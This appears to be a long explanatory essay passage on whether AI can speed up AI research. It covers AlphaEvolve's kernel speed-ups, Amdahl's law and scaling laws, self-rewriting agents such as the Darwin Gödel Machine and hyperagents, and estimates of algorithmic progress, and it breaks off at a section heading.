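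AlphaEvolve also worked on a program that looks for new ways to multiply matrices. It changed how that program sets its starting values, how it updates them, and which error it tries to reduce. Running the original program for longer would not have done any of this, so this was program search. The improved program found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method, from 1969, needed 49. The new method is a mathematical discovery, but it is still strict optimisation, because a developer who used it in training would get the same model as before, apart from rounding errors.

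### From a faster routine to a faster training run

AlphaEvolve's new way of dividing the work made the Gemini routine 23 percent faster, but Google DeepMind reports that total training time fell by only 1 percent. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture, explains the difference. Suppose a training run takes one unit of time, and a single routine takes up a fraction $f$ of it. If an engineer makes that routine $s$ times as fast, it now takes $f/s$, while the rest of the run still takes $1-f$. The speed-up of the whole run is therefore

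$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If a routine takes 20 percent of a run's time, making the routine 52 times as fast makes the whole run about 1.24 times as fast. If it takes 50 percent, the whole run becomes about 1.96 times as fast. An infinitely fast routine would raise those figures only to 1.25 and 2, so in both cases the engineer already has nearly all of the available gain and should work on something else.

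The formula can also be used to estimate the routine's share of training time. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast saves about 19 percent of its own time. For that to cut total training time by 1 percent, the routine must have taken up about 5 percent of it. (If Google DeepMind means that the routine's running time fell by 23 percent, the share is closer to 4 percent.) Even if AlphaEvolve had made the routine infinitely fast, Gemini's training time would have fallen by only about 5 percent. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, another heavily used routine, by up to 32.5 percent, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for the effect on a whole model.

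Speeding up many routines at once avoids much of this limit, and some companies report far larger gains. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a follow-up on the system's first year, reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. It also reports that Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, made its models of atomic forces about four times faster to train and run. These figures come from a vendor promoting its product, and it gives no details of the original code. Google had probably tuned Gemini's training much more thoroughly than either customer had tuned its own, which would leave fewer improvements for AlphaEvolve to find.

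Klarna's model also improved in quality. Running the same computation faster can't improve quality by itself. Either Klarna used some of the saved time for extra training, or AlphaEvolve changed what the program computed, in which case part of the result came from program search.

Meta has a similar system for writing a model's low-level routines, or kernels. In one case study, *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads. The system combined a matrix multiplication with the step that rescales its results, so that intermediate numbers could stay in the chip's own memory. An expert might well have thought of this, but finding block sizes that work across many different inputs takes a lot of trial and error. The paper concludes that automated code can match an expert's while cutting development time from weeks to hours. Much of the benefit may therefore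 be the engineering time saved.

### A fifty-fold speed-up, and where it started

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

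Judging by these numbers, nobody had seriously optimised the starting code, although Anthropic doesn't describe how much work had already gone into it. If a version 52 times as fast was possible, the original ran at less than 2 percent of the achievable speed, and a person could quadruple that speed in a working day. No company paying for a large training run could afford to leave its code so inefficient.

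Anthropic also says in a footnote that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that readers shouldn't take it for a real-world training speed-up. The company thinks comparisons over time and with people are more informative. On the same task, Claude's result grew about seventeenfold in less than a year, going from slightly below what a person achieves in several hours to far above it. This is good evidence that Claude rapidly got better at optimising code, but not that Anthropic's own training runs became anything like 52 times as fast.

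*Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes its tests), reports an even larger gain, a 399-fold speed-up on a kernel task. Anthropic still judged that the risks it associates with automated AI research did not yet apply to the model, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. The company evidently doesn't regard such speed-ups on set tasks as proof that a model can take over its researchers' work.

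### From saved time to a lower loss

If faster code halves the time a training run takes, the developer can save the spare compute or use it to train a larger model on more data. Using it has the same effect as buying twice as many chips. Researchers therefore talk about effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. To estimate its yearly growth, Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

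The factor of 3 is based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A faster kernel would barely change that number, because it mostly performs the same operations in less time. It raises effective compute by letting each chip perform more operations per second.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles in a little over three and a half months. Klarna's doubling of training speed therefore equals about three and a half months of progress at the general trend. The 1 percent saving in Gemini's training time equals about a day and a half.

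The next step is from compute to the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts. A language model's loss is low if it gave a high probability to the word or word fragment that actually came next. When developers increase compute and use it well, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve called a scaling law, which often has roughly this form:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

$C$ is the compute used in training, and $L(C)$ is the resulting loss. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. Some of that remaining loss is unavoidable because no model can predict with certainty how a person will finish a sentence. The rest of $L(C)$, $aC^{-b}$, is the reducible loss. The constant $a$ sets its size, and the exponent $b$ sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate the constants by training models of several sizes and fitting a curve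 to the results.

For example, if $b = 0.05$, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11 percent, since $10^{-0.05}$ is about 0.89. If the total loss was 2.0 and the unavoidable part was 1.5, the new total is about 1.95. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly a million ($2^{20}$) times as much compute.

Combining this curve with Amdahl's law shows what a 52-fold speed-up would buy. The table assumes that the developer spends all of the saved time on more training:

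| Share of the run that becomes 52 times as fast | Speed-up of the whole run | Cut in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 1.24 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 1.96 | 3.3% |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10% |
| 100% | 52 | 18% |

The exact percentages depend on $b$, but with any small exponent, developers must speed up nearly the whole run before the loss falls much, and even then it falls far less than the speed rises. Genewein and colleagues add that scaling laws have predicted the benefits of more compute very well over a limited range, but that simple versions sometimes break down. A curve fitted to past models may therefore be a poor guide to a much larger model.

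### Loss is a poor measure of ability

An 11 percent cut in the reducible loss may correspond to a large gain in ability or to almost none, because the loss is an average over an enormous amount of text. Much of that text is easy to predict once a model has learned grammar and common phrases, and the few words that determine whether a proof is correct hardly affect the average.

Small improvements can also compound over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish the task about 0.6 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will finish about 37 percent of the time. A gain of four percentage points per step can therefore make a useless product usable, which someone looking only at single-step accuracy would miss.

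In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert stresses the opposite possibility. Developers have long known that a model can score higher on accuracy without being more useful to its users. Lambert argues that scaling laws give good reason to expect the loss to keep falling, but don't show whether a lower loss will be worth more economically. An AI agent that tunes a training program to reduce one number may therefore reduce it without making the model noticeably better.

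Faster code may not improve some abilities at all. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of storing new memories, and a model with frozen weights can't update them from later experience, however low its loss.

The value of a speed-up also depends on how capability grows with effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues say nobody can settle yet. Each further step in capability may take ten times as much effective compute as the last. In that case, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, capability rises one step a year, and code that runs twice as fast adds less than a third of a step. If capability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, the same code doubles capability. Results on many benchmarks have recently improved at an accelerating pace, which is some evidence against the slower kind of growth. But developers also changed other things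 in that period, including training methods, so the results don't isolate the effect of extra compute.

### Faster code as a substitute for more chips

The link between loss and ability is uncertain, but a model trained with a faster version of the same program is no more capable than the model the slow version would have produced with more chips or more time. Strict code optimisation can therefore take AI only as far as the same method would go with more compute, so it is enough to reach AGI only if scaling up that method is enough.

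The same holds after training. A company that makes a finished model run faster can serve more users, run more copies, or let the model reason longer before it answers, which can improve the answers. But the company could have gotten the same answers from the slower code by paying for more computation.

In scaling-law terms, strict optimisation increases $C$ without changing the curve, while a new idea, such as a different architecture or training objective, can change it. If a better learning method raised $b$ from 0.05 to 0.06, halving the reducible loss would take about 100,000 times the compute instead of a million times. The new method's advantage over the old one would also keep growing with scale, whereas a speed-up multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale.

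Effective compute can hide this difference because it converts every kind of progress into an equivalent number of chips. The conversion makes sense if the old method would have reached the same performance with enough chips. But if the old method levels off below that performance, no number of chips is equivalent to the new method. Effective compute can therefore rise tenfold every year without showing whether the current approach can reach human level.

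Faster code does have one practical advantage over extra chips, because it can shorten steps that have to follow one another. That matters for tasks with a deadline, such as steering a robot or replying in conversation. It also matters for any definition of AGI that counts speed, though on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale even full marks for speed would raise GPT-5's total only from 57 to 64.

In another respect, faster code is worth less than more hardware, because its gains run out sooner. Once a program keeps a chip fully busy with necessary arithmetic, it can be sped up only by finding a method that needs less arithmetic, like the 48-multiplication method. A training run at 40 percent of its chips' maximum rate can speed up at most 2.5-fold before reaching that limit. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, hardware and spending together grow about 3.75-fold a year, so they would deliver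 the same gain in about eight months and could then do so again.

Faster code could still make an otherwise unaffordable training run affordable. If the current method would produce AGI with twice today's largest budget, doubling the code's speed would be enough. Whether any amount of scaling would produce AGI is a separate dispute, and even Anthropic, which expects rapid progress, accepts that it might not. In one future Anthropic describes, more compute and data can't produce the judgement that distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the architecture behind all current frontier models. Anthropic considers this future unlikely because every ability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve. If it's wrong, faster Transformer code alone would not solve the problem.

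### Cheaper experiments

Faster code can also contribute indirectly, by helping people or AI systems find new ideas sooner. AI researchers learn mostly by experiment. They change an architecture or training method, train a model, and see whether it improves. If each experiment takes half as long, the same chips can run twice as many. Even if scaling the current method never leads to AGI, faster code could shorten the search for a new method that does, though the advance would then come from the new method.

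Anthropic considers this route important. It argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view, the pace of research depends largely on how quickly a laboratory can run experiments and how many it can run at once.

Amdahl's law applies to research projects too. Suppose researchers spend four weeks of a ten-week project waiting for training runs to finish. Code that runs twice as fast saves two weeks, so the project speeds up by a factor of 1.25. Instant experiments would still leave six weeks of planning, programming and interpreting results. AI systems can shorten the programming as well, but Anthropic has found that human review of code became a new bottleneck as its engineers began to produce much more of it with Claude's help.

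Lambert expects a similar limit on the number of AI agents that one researcher can direct. Three or four agents working on different parts of a problem help a lot. Some people can make good use of thirty or forty, but few could come up with 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. He thinks AI models will soon have the same problem when they direct other agents. He also thinks better infrastructure brings a fixed improvement in the rate and scale of experiments.

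How much sooner a new idea would arrive depends on where such ideas come from. If one experiment in a thousand leads to an important discovery and a laboratory runs a hundred a month, it will wait ten months on average. Running two hundred a month cuts the wait to five. But this holds only if the experiments include the right ones. If nobody has thought of the change that matters, a laboratory could run ten times as many variations on its existing method and still miss it.

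Lambert has this second situation in mind when he writes that AI will make the industry much better at "hill climbing", or improving an existing approach in small steps. He doubts that it will bring the shifts needed for new kinds of AI, such as models that keep learning after training. Anthropic could reply that small steps have produced most of the progress so far. That would be a good reason to expect faster progress on the current path, but a weaker reason to expect a new path. Anthropic itself says the largest ideas are rare, and a handful of examples can't show whether more experiments would have produced them sooner.

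Small experiments can also mislead researchers. To save compute, researchers usually test ideas on small models first, but a method that looks best there may lose its advantage in a large model, and an idea that helps only at large scale may look worthless in a small test. Faster code makes larger tests more practical, but a test that needs a hundred times the compute of a small experiment still takes so much after a twofold speed-up that a laboratory can run only a few.

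## What have programs that rewrite their own code achieved?

Programs that rewrite themselves come closer to what Good and Yudkowsky had in mind than systems that speed up a training program without changing their own design. Since 2023, researchers have built several self-rewriting programs that work. These programs change the software around an AI model but not the model itself.

### A proof before every change

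The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, call it the strictest mathematical version of recursive self-improvement. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after formally proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Its proof searcher, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it, looks for a proof that a rewrite will increase expected utility, meaning how well the machine can expect to do at its goal. The proof must cover all the rewrite's consequences, including its effect on later rewrites, so the machine can also change its proof searcher under the same rule.

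This rule excludes changes that only look good on a few tests, but it also excludes almost any useful change to a modern AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool should help, but it may confuse the agent if it suits a different setup. Proving that it helps would require deriving how a model with billions of weights will use it on unfamiliar problems, and no existing theory can do this. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang add that improvement is undecidable in general, so no program can correctly determine, for every possible rewrite, whether it would help. The Gödel machine has remained theoretical, and its successors test their changes instead of proving that they help.

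### Testing instead of proof

An early example is the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. As *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) explains, it begins with a simple "seed improver", a program that asks a language model for better versions of other programs. The improver is a program too, so it can work on itself:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

Here $I_{t-1}$ is the current improver and $L$ is the language model. The improver takes its own code as input and produces the next improver, $I_t$. The meta-utility, $\hat{u}$, scores an improver by how good its solutions to other tasks are. STOP assumes that a program good at improving those solutions will also be good at improving itself. The model found worthwhile improvements less often when the researchers replaced the scoring function's code with a less exact description in English.

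STOP rewrites only its scaffold, the prompts, tools and control code around a trained model. $L$ is the same in every round.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applies this approach to an agent that writes software. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains a single simple one, and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
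3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the child still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

An agent is more likely to be chosen as a parent if it scores well and has few working children. If neither has children yet, an agent that solves 50 percent of tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 20 percent. Once the better agent has ten working children and the other still has none, the two are about equally likely to be chosen. This keeps the search from focusing only on the current leader.

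Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the frozen model. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults and feature requests from open-source software, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Claude still wrote the changes in that run, but OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the exercises. The DGM's changes to its own code included a tool that could edit part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and a procedure for attempting a problem several times and having a model choose the best attempt.

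The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about 22,000 dollars. OpenHands, an agent designed by people and running on the same Claude model, solved 51 percent of the same 200 tasks. The DGM had roughly matched this human-designed agent, starting from an agent that its designers had deliberately kept simple.

### Better edits or more selection?

Three control runs each removed part of the method. In the first, the original agent did all the editing, so better agents never edited themselves, and the best SWE-bench score was 39 percent. In the second, the system always continued from its highest-scoring agent and reached 39.7 percent. In the third, it kept no archive, always continued from the latest working version, and reached only 23 percent. The first and third runs cost about 10,000 dollars each, less than half as much as the full DGM for the same number of rounds, so the comparison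 does not control for budget.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) found that higher-scoring agents in the DGM's public logs did not make more valuable edits. If they had, that could explain the gap, and it would be recursive self-improvement in the full sense. The DGM picks the failed task at random, so if an edit responds to that failure, the edited agent should fix it more often than it fixes its parent's other failures. Across 145 edits, the edited agents fixed the chosen failure 12 times, compared with about 16 expected by chance. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six others.

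He then simulated the run using edits that had no effect on average, some helping and others hurting, and kept the DGM's rules for choosing among them. The best simulated agent typically reached 51 percent, almost exactly the real result. Selection is therefore enough to explain the rise, but the simulation took its settings from the same logs, so it doesn't rule out other causes.

Self-editing had one clear benefit, which was to produce more working agents for selection. When agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, 49 percent of attempts produced a working child, and the rate rose during the run. When the original agent did all the editing, the rate was 33 percent, and it fell from 42 to 23 percent as the code moved further from the original version. The gain from self-editing is limited because the success rate can't exceed 100 percent.

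A robotics experiment also distinguished improvement through revision from lucky first drafts. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a frozen model write, test and repair control programs for simulated robot arms. Five of the seven programs that passed the final evaluation came from first drafts that already met the targets, so repeated revision had contributed little to them. Yet in all eight controlled comparisons, repairing an earlier version gave a better program than starting again. Most of the advantage came from having the earlier code to work from, and test feedback seemed to add a little more. Loops like these can accumulate good code even if the model never gets better at writing it.

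Yampolskiy calls recursive self-improvement "strong" only when a system improves its ability to improve. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang judge that no deployed system has convincingly achieved this.

### Successors that change the search

Several later systems try to improve the search. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, which always builds on its best version, went from 17 to 53 percent on 50 SWE-bench problems in 15 rounds, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). The Huxley–Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by its whole "clade", a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). An agent that solves 35 percent of tasks can therefore rank above one that solves 45 percent if its descendants tend to be much better. The DGM's results support this approach, since the line leading to its best agent included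 two agents that scored below their parents. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley–Gödel Machine scored 56.7 percent on a 60-task version of SWE-bench. The Huxley–Gödel Machine and the DGM used different models, so their scores don't show which search is better.

In the DGM, people wrote the procedure that turns a failure into an instruction for the next edit, and the system can't alter it. Meta's hyperagents can rewrite this procedure too (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperagents*). They added a log of which changes had helped and a written memory of earlier attempts, with notes on what to try next. The rules for picking parents and scoring agents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

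Other researchers do change the model's weights. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang list GENOME, which applies evolutionary search to a small set of added weights, and other systems train a model on edits it generated. Retraining could in principle remove a limit that changes to the scaffold cannot, but each trial takes more computation.

### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

An agent that has become good only at the benchmark used to select it is no closer to AGI. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore tested the DGM's best agents on a different benchmark from the one used to score them during the search, or with a different model attempting the tasks:

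| Agent developed on | Tested on | Original agent | Best DGM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

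The agent developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one developed on Polyglot itself, so its better tools evidently help with programming in general. The agent developed on Polyglot gained little on other tests, and changing its model removed nearly all of its advantage. Even the broadest of these tests covers a narrow range of work. The 200 SWE-bench tasks come from three projects, all written in Python.

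Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the original DGM on two tasks outside programming: predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. Its median score was zero on both, but it did much better after people rewrote its instructions for each field. The hyperagents didn't need people to do this. On paper-review test tasks kept out of the search, they scored 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for an existing reviewing agent.

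Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also ran a harder test of whether skill at improving agents carries over to a new field. They took hyperagents developed on tasks involving papers and robots, froze their improvement procedure, and had them build agents that grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the best graders agreed with human experts 63 percent of the time, while those built by an untrained hyperagent had a median score of zero. Transferring only the improvement procedure worked almost as well as transferring everything. This is the best evidence so far that such a system can learn something general about improvement. The result is also close to what Chollet means by intelligence, because the system acquired a new skill in fewer attempts.

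But the zeros exaggerate the difference. The original agent failed because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. The head start also mostly disappeared when both kinds of hyperagent could keep rewriting their improvement procedures for 200 rounds. The experienced ones reached 64 percent and the new ones 61 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

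### When self-revision levels off

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask when a loop of this kind must run out of improvements. Suppose the system's quality starts at $V_0$, can never exceed a ceiling $B$, and rises on average by $\eta_t$ in round $t$. The gains can't add up to more than the room available:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V_0$$

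If an agent starts at 20 percent and its ceiling is 50, it can gain at most 30 points. However long it runs, no more than 30 rounds can each add a full point, and its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. Gains can stay above some fixed size forever only if there is no ceiling, which requires the set of changes the system can reach to keep growing. That growth doesn't guarantee steady gains, because each addition may be worth less than the last.

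The mathematics is simple, and most of the dispute will be about its assumptions that quality has a maximum and that each round helps on average. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues add two assumptions about systems with a frozen model. One is that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable changes, as when an agent writes a testing tool that lets it check repairs it couldn't check before. The other is that the frozen model still imposes a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. If both hold, a self-rewriting agent could improve in bursts for a long time, but only a change to the model could take it past that ceiling. Running more copies and picking the best one's answer wouldn't help either, because that answer can be no better than the best copy can produce.

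The evidence from Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues fits this account without confirming it. They gave Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 software faults, and the average gain shrank from round to round. But the models solved the easier tasks first, which would produce the same pattern. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also fell as the session went on, as it did in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools. The researchers propose a direct test but haven't run it. It would hold the model fixed, add tools one at a time, and measure whether the model can solve tasks that it had never solved in many earlier attempts.

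In the DGM's results, a better scaffold tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without any change to the model. Either the scaffold extended what the model could do, or the original tools were so clumsy that they hid what it could already do. Nobody has measured any model's ceiling, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether that ceiling is above or below human level.

### Early and cheap experiments

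Defenders of these systems reply that critics are judging a research field by its first prototypes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that language models also needed a great deal of computation at first, and that the human-built agents these systems compete with required expensive experts. They expect costs to fall and models to improve. They did not retrain the underlying model because doing so would have cost too much, and they leave open whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run.

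The reply is fair about the ceiling, since eighty rounds with a model from 2024 can't show where a much longer run with a current model would stop. It is less convincing against He's analysis, because a larger budget allows more rounds of selection but doesn't make any single edit better. Better edits would require models that can work out why an agent failed. A separate experiment by He gave some support for this. A small model fixed a failure more often after seeing that failure than after seeing a similar one, but the fix did not reliably help on new questions.

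Low starting scores also make the early results look more impressive. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues started from a strong human-designed grader, 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full mathematics benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues hope that later versions will also improve the model by rewriting their own training code. Testing one DGM agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about 350 dollars. To test each change to the training code, researchers would have to pay to train a model with it.

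## Did past advances in AI come from new ideas or from refinement?

Human researchers, not self-rewriting programs, found the changes to architecture and training that produced today's models. If most of the progress came from small improvements to a known method, AI systems that are good at making such improvements could take over much of the work. If it came from a few large ideas, those systems could refine the current method for years without finding the next one.

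Measures of algorithmic progress cover changes in what a model computes or learns from, and barely capture code optimisation in the strict sense. New ideas and refinement are both changes of the first kind, and the dispute is over whether a few of those changes mattered far more than the rest.

### Measuring progress at a fixed level of performance

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by picking a level of performance and tracking how much compute a developer needs to reach it. If a score takes 900 units of compute one year and 300 the next, algorithms have improved threefold. An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019.

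Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for language. They gathered test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with the date built in:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}}\,e^{-g(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}\,e^{-h(Y-Y_0)}$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of weights, $D$ the amount of training text and $Y$ the year. The other letters are constants. Without the exponential terms, this is an ordinary scaling law, in which bigger models and more text reduce the loss. The exponentials represent algorithmic progress, shrinking both error terms every year even if $N$ and $D$ stay the same. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold fall each year.

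Compute grew much faster than algorithms improved. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that algorithms contributed a factor of about 22,000 over the period and compute a factor of around ten million.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance by benchmark scores instead of loss. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models master them, so the researchers used overlaps among 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale. They then assumed that a model's capability $S$ depends on its training compute $F$ and the quality of its algorithms $b$:

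$$S = k \ln F + b$$

The constant $k$ measures the benefit of extra compute. Comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama families, which share a training method, gives an estimate of 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year. To match a year's gain through compute alone, a developer would need about six times as much compute ($e^{0.297/0.168}$).

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Using models from 2023 to 2025, it measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute with which any model had yet reached each score on a composite of ten benchmarks fell. The median decline across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

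| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Initial training, measured by loss | about 3× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, measured by benchmarks | about 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with earlier leaders | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× around a forecast of 20× |

### Why the estimates differ

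MIRI's number is higher partly because catching up is easier than leading. Once one company has reached a level of performance, others know it is possible and may learn how. They can also train a small model on a large one's outputs, which is called distillation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A high catch-up rate therefore shows that the compute needed to match an existing capability is falling quickly, but the best models may be improving much more slowly.

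The estimates also cover different kinds of training. The 2024 study deliberately left out gains from post-training, which is the further training and other enhancements that follow a model's initial training on text. MIRI's estimate includes those gains.

All of these methods are fragile. In the 2025 benchmark study, the Llama 2 family gives a rate of about 4 and Llama 3.1 about 20, and nobody has explained the difference. MIRI's rates for individual score levels run from about 2 to 30,000. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* blamed its high average on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. The author reran the analysis without those two models. The average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so they were not the main cause.

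The 2024 study treated every laboratory's algorithms as equally good on any given date, according to an Epoch AI article by one of the study's researchers. The true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated. The article's best guess for all training is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. A fall of several times a year seems likely, but the precise figures deserve little trust, and none of them shows which changes caused the fall.

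### One architecture, most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more training compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | Older equivalent | Compute saved by the modern one |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87× |
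| AdamW, a rule for adjusting weights | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

Multiplying gains like these exaggerates their combined effect. When the researchers reverted four components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, while multiplying the losses from reverting each one separately predicted a factor of 3.55. They compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might well run worse than it did in a Model T.

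The components couldn't explain a 22,000-fold gain, so the researchers examined the change in architecture. Before 2017, the leading language models were often LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one piece at a time and keep a running summary. A transformer can access every earlier piece directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern transformers and 2017-style transformers at many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a scaling law to each.

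The exponent, which sets how quickly the reducible loss falls as compute grows, was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Years of adjustments to the components had barely changed the slope, whereas the new architecture had made it much steeper. A steeper slope means an advantage that grows with scale. If a transformer with compute $C_T$ matches an LSTM with compute $C_L$, then

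$$\frac{C_L}{C_T} \propto C_T^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C_T^{\,0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Based on the fitted curves, it was about 77-fold at 2017 budgets.

The researchers found one other change whose value grew with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that the amount of training text should grow just as fast. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of following the newer advice, on the assumption that developers had followed the older advice until then. Their estimate for 2023 budgets is:

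| Change | Efficiency gain | Equivalent doublings | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| **Total** | **3,360×** | **11.7** | **100%** |

The shares are measured in doublings because the gains multiply. "Everything else" includes mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. The researchers credit these models with a twofold gain, based on earlier studies. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. The researchers suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and many small untested changes could explain some of the difference.

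This is the strongest evidence that a single idea dominated, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$ operations, while the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude further. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction would move the total gain to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, even with the curves held to the measured results at the small end. The two largest changes would still account for most of the gain in each case. A more serious risk is that a better-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

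### How much of the progress was really scale?

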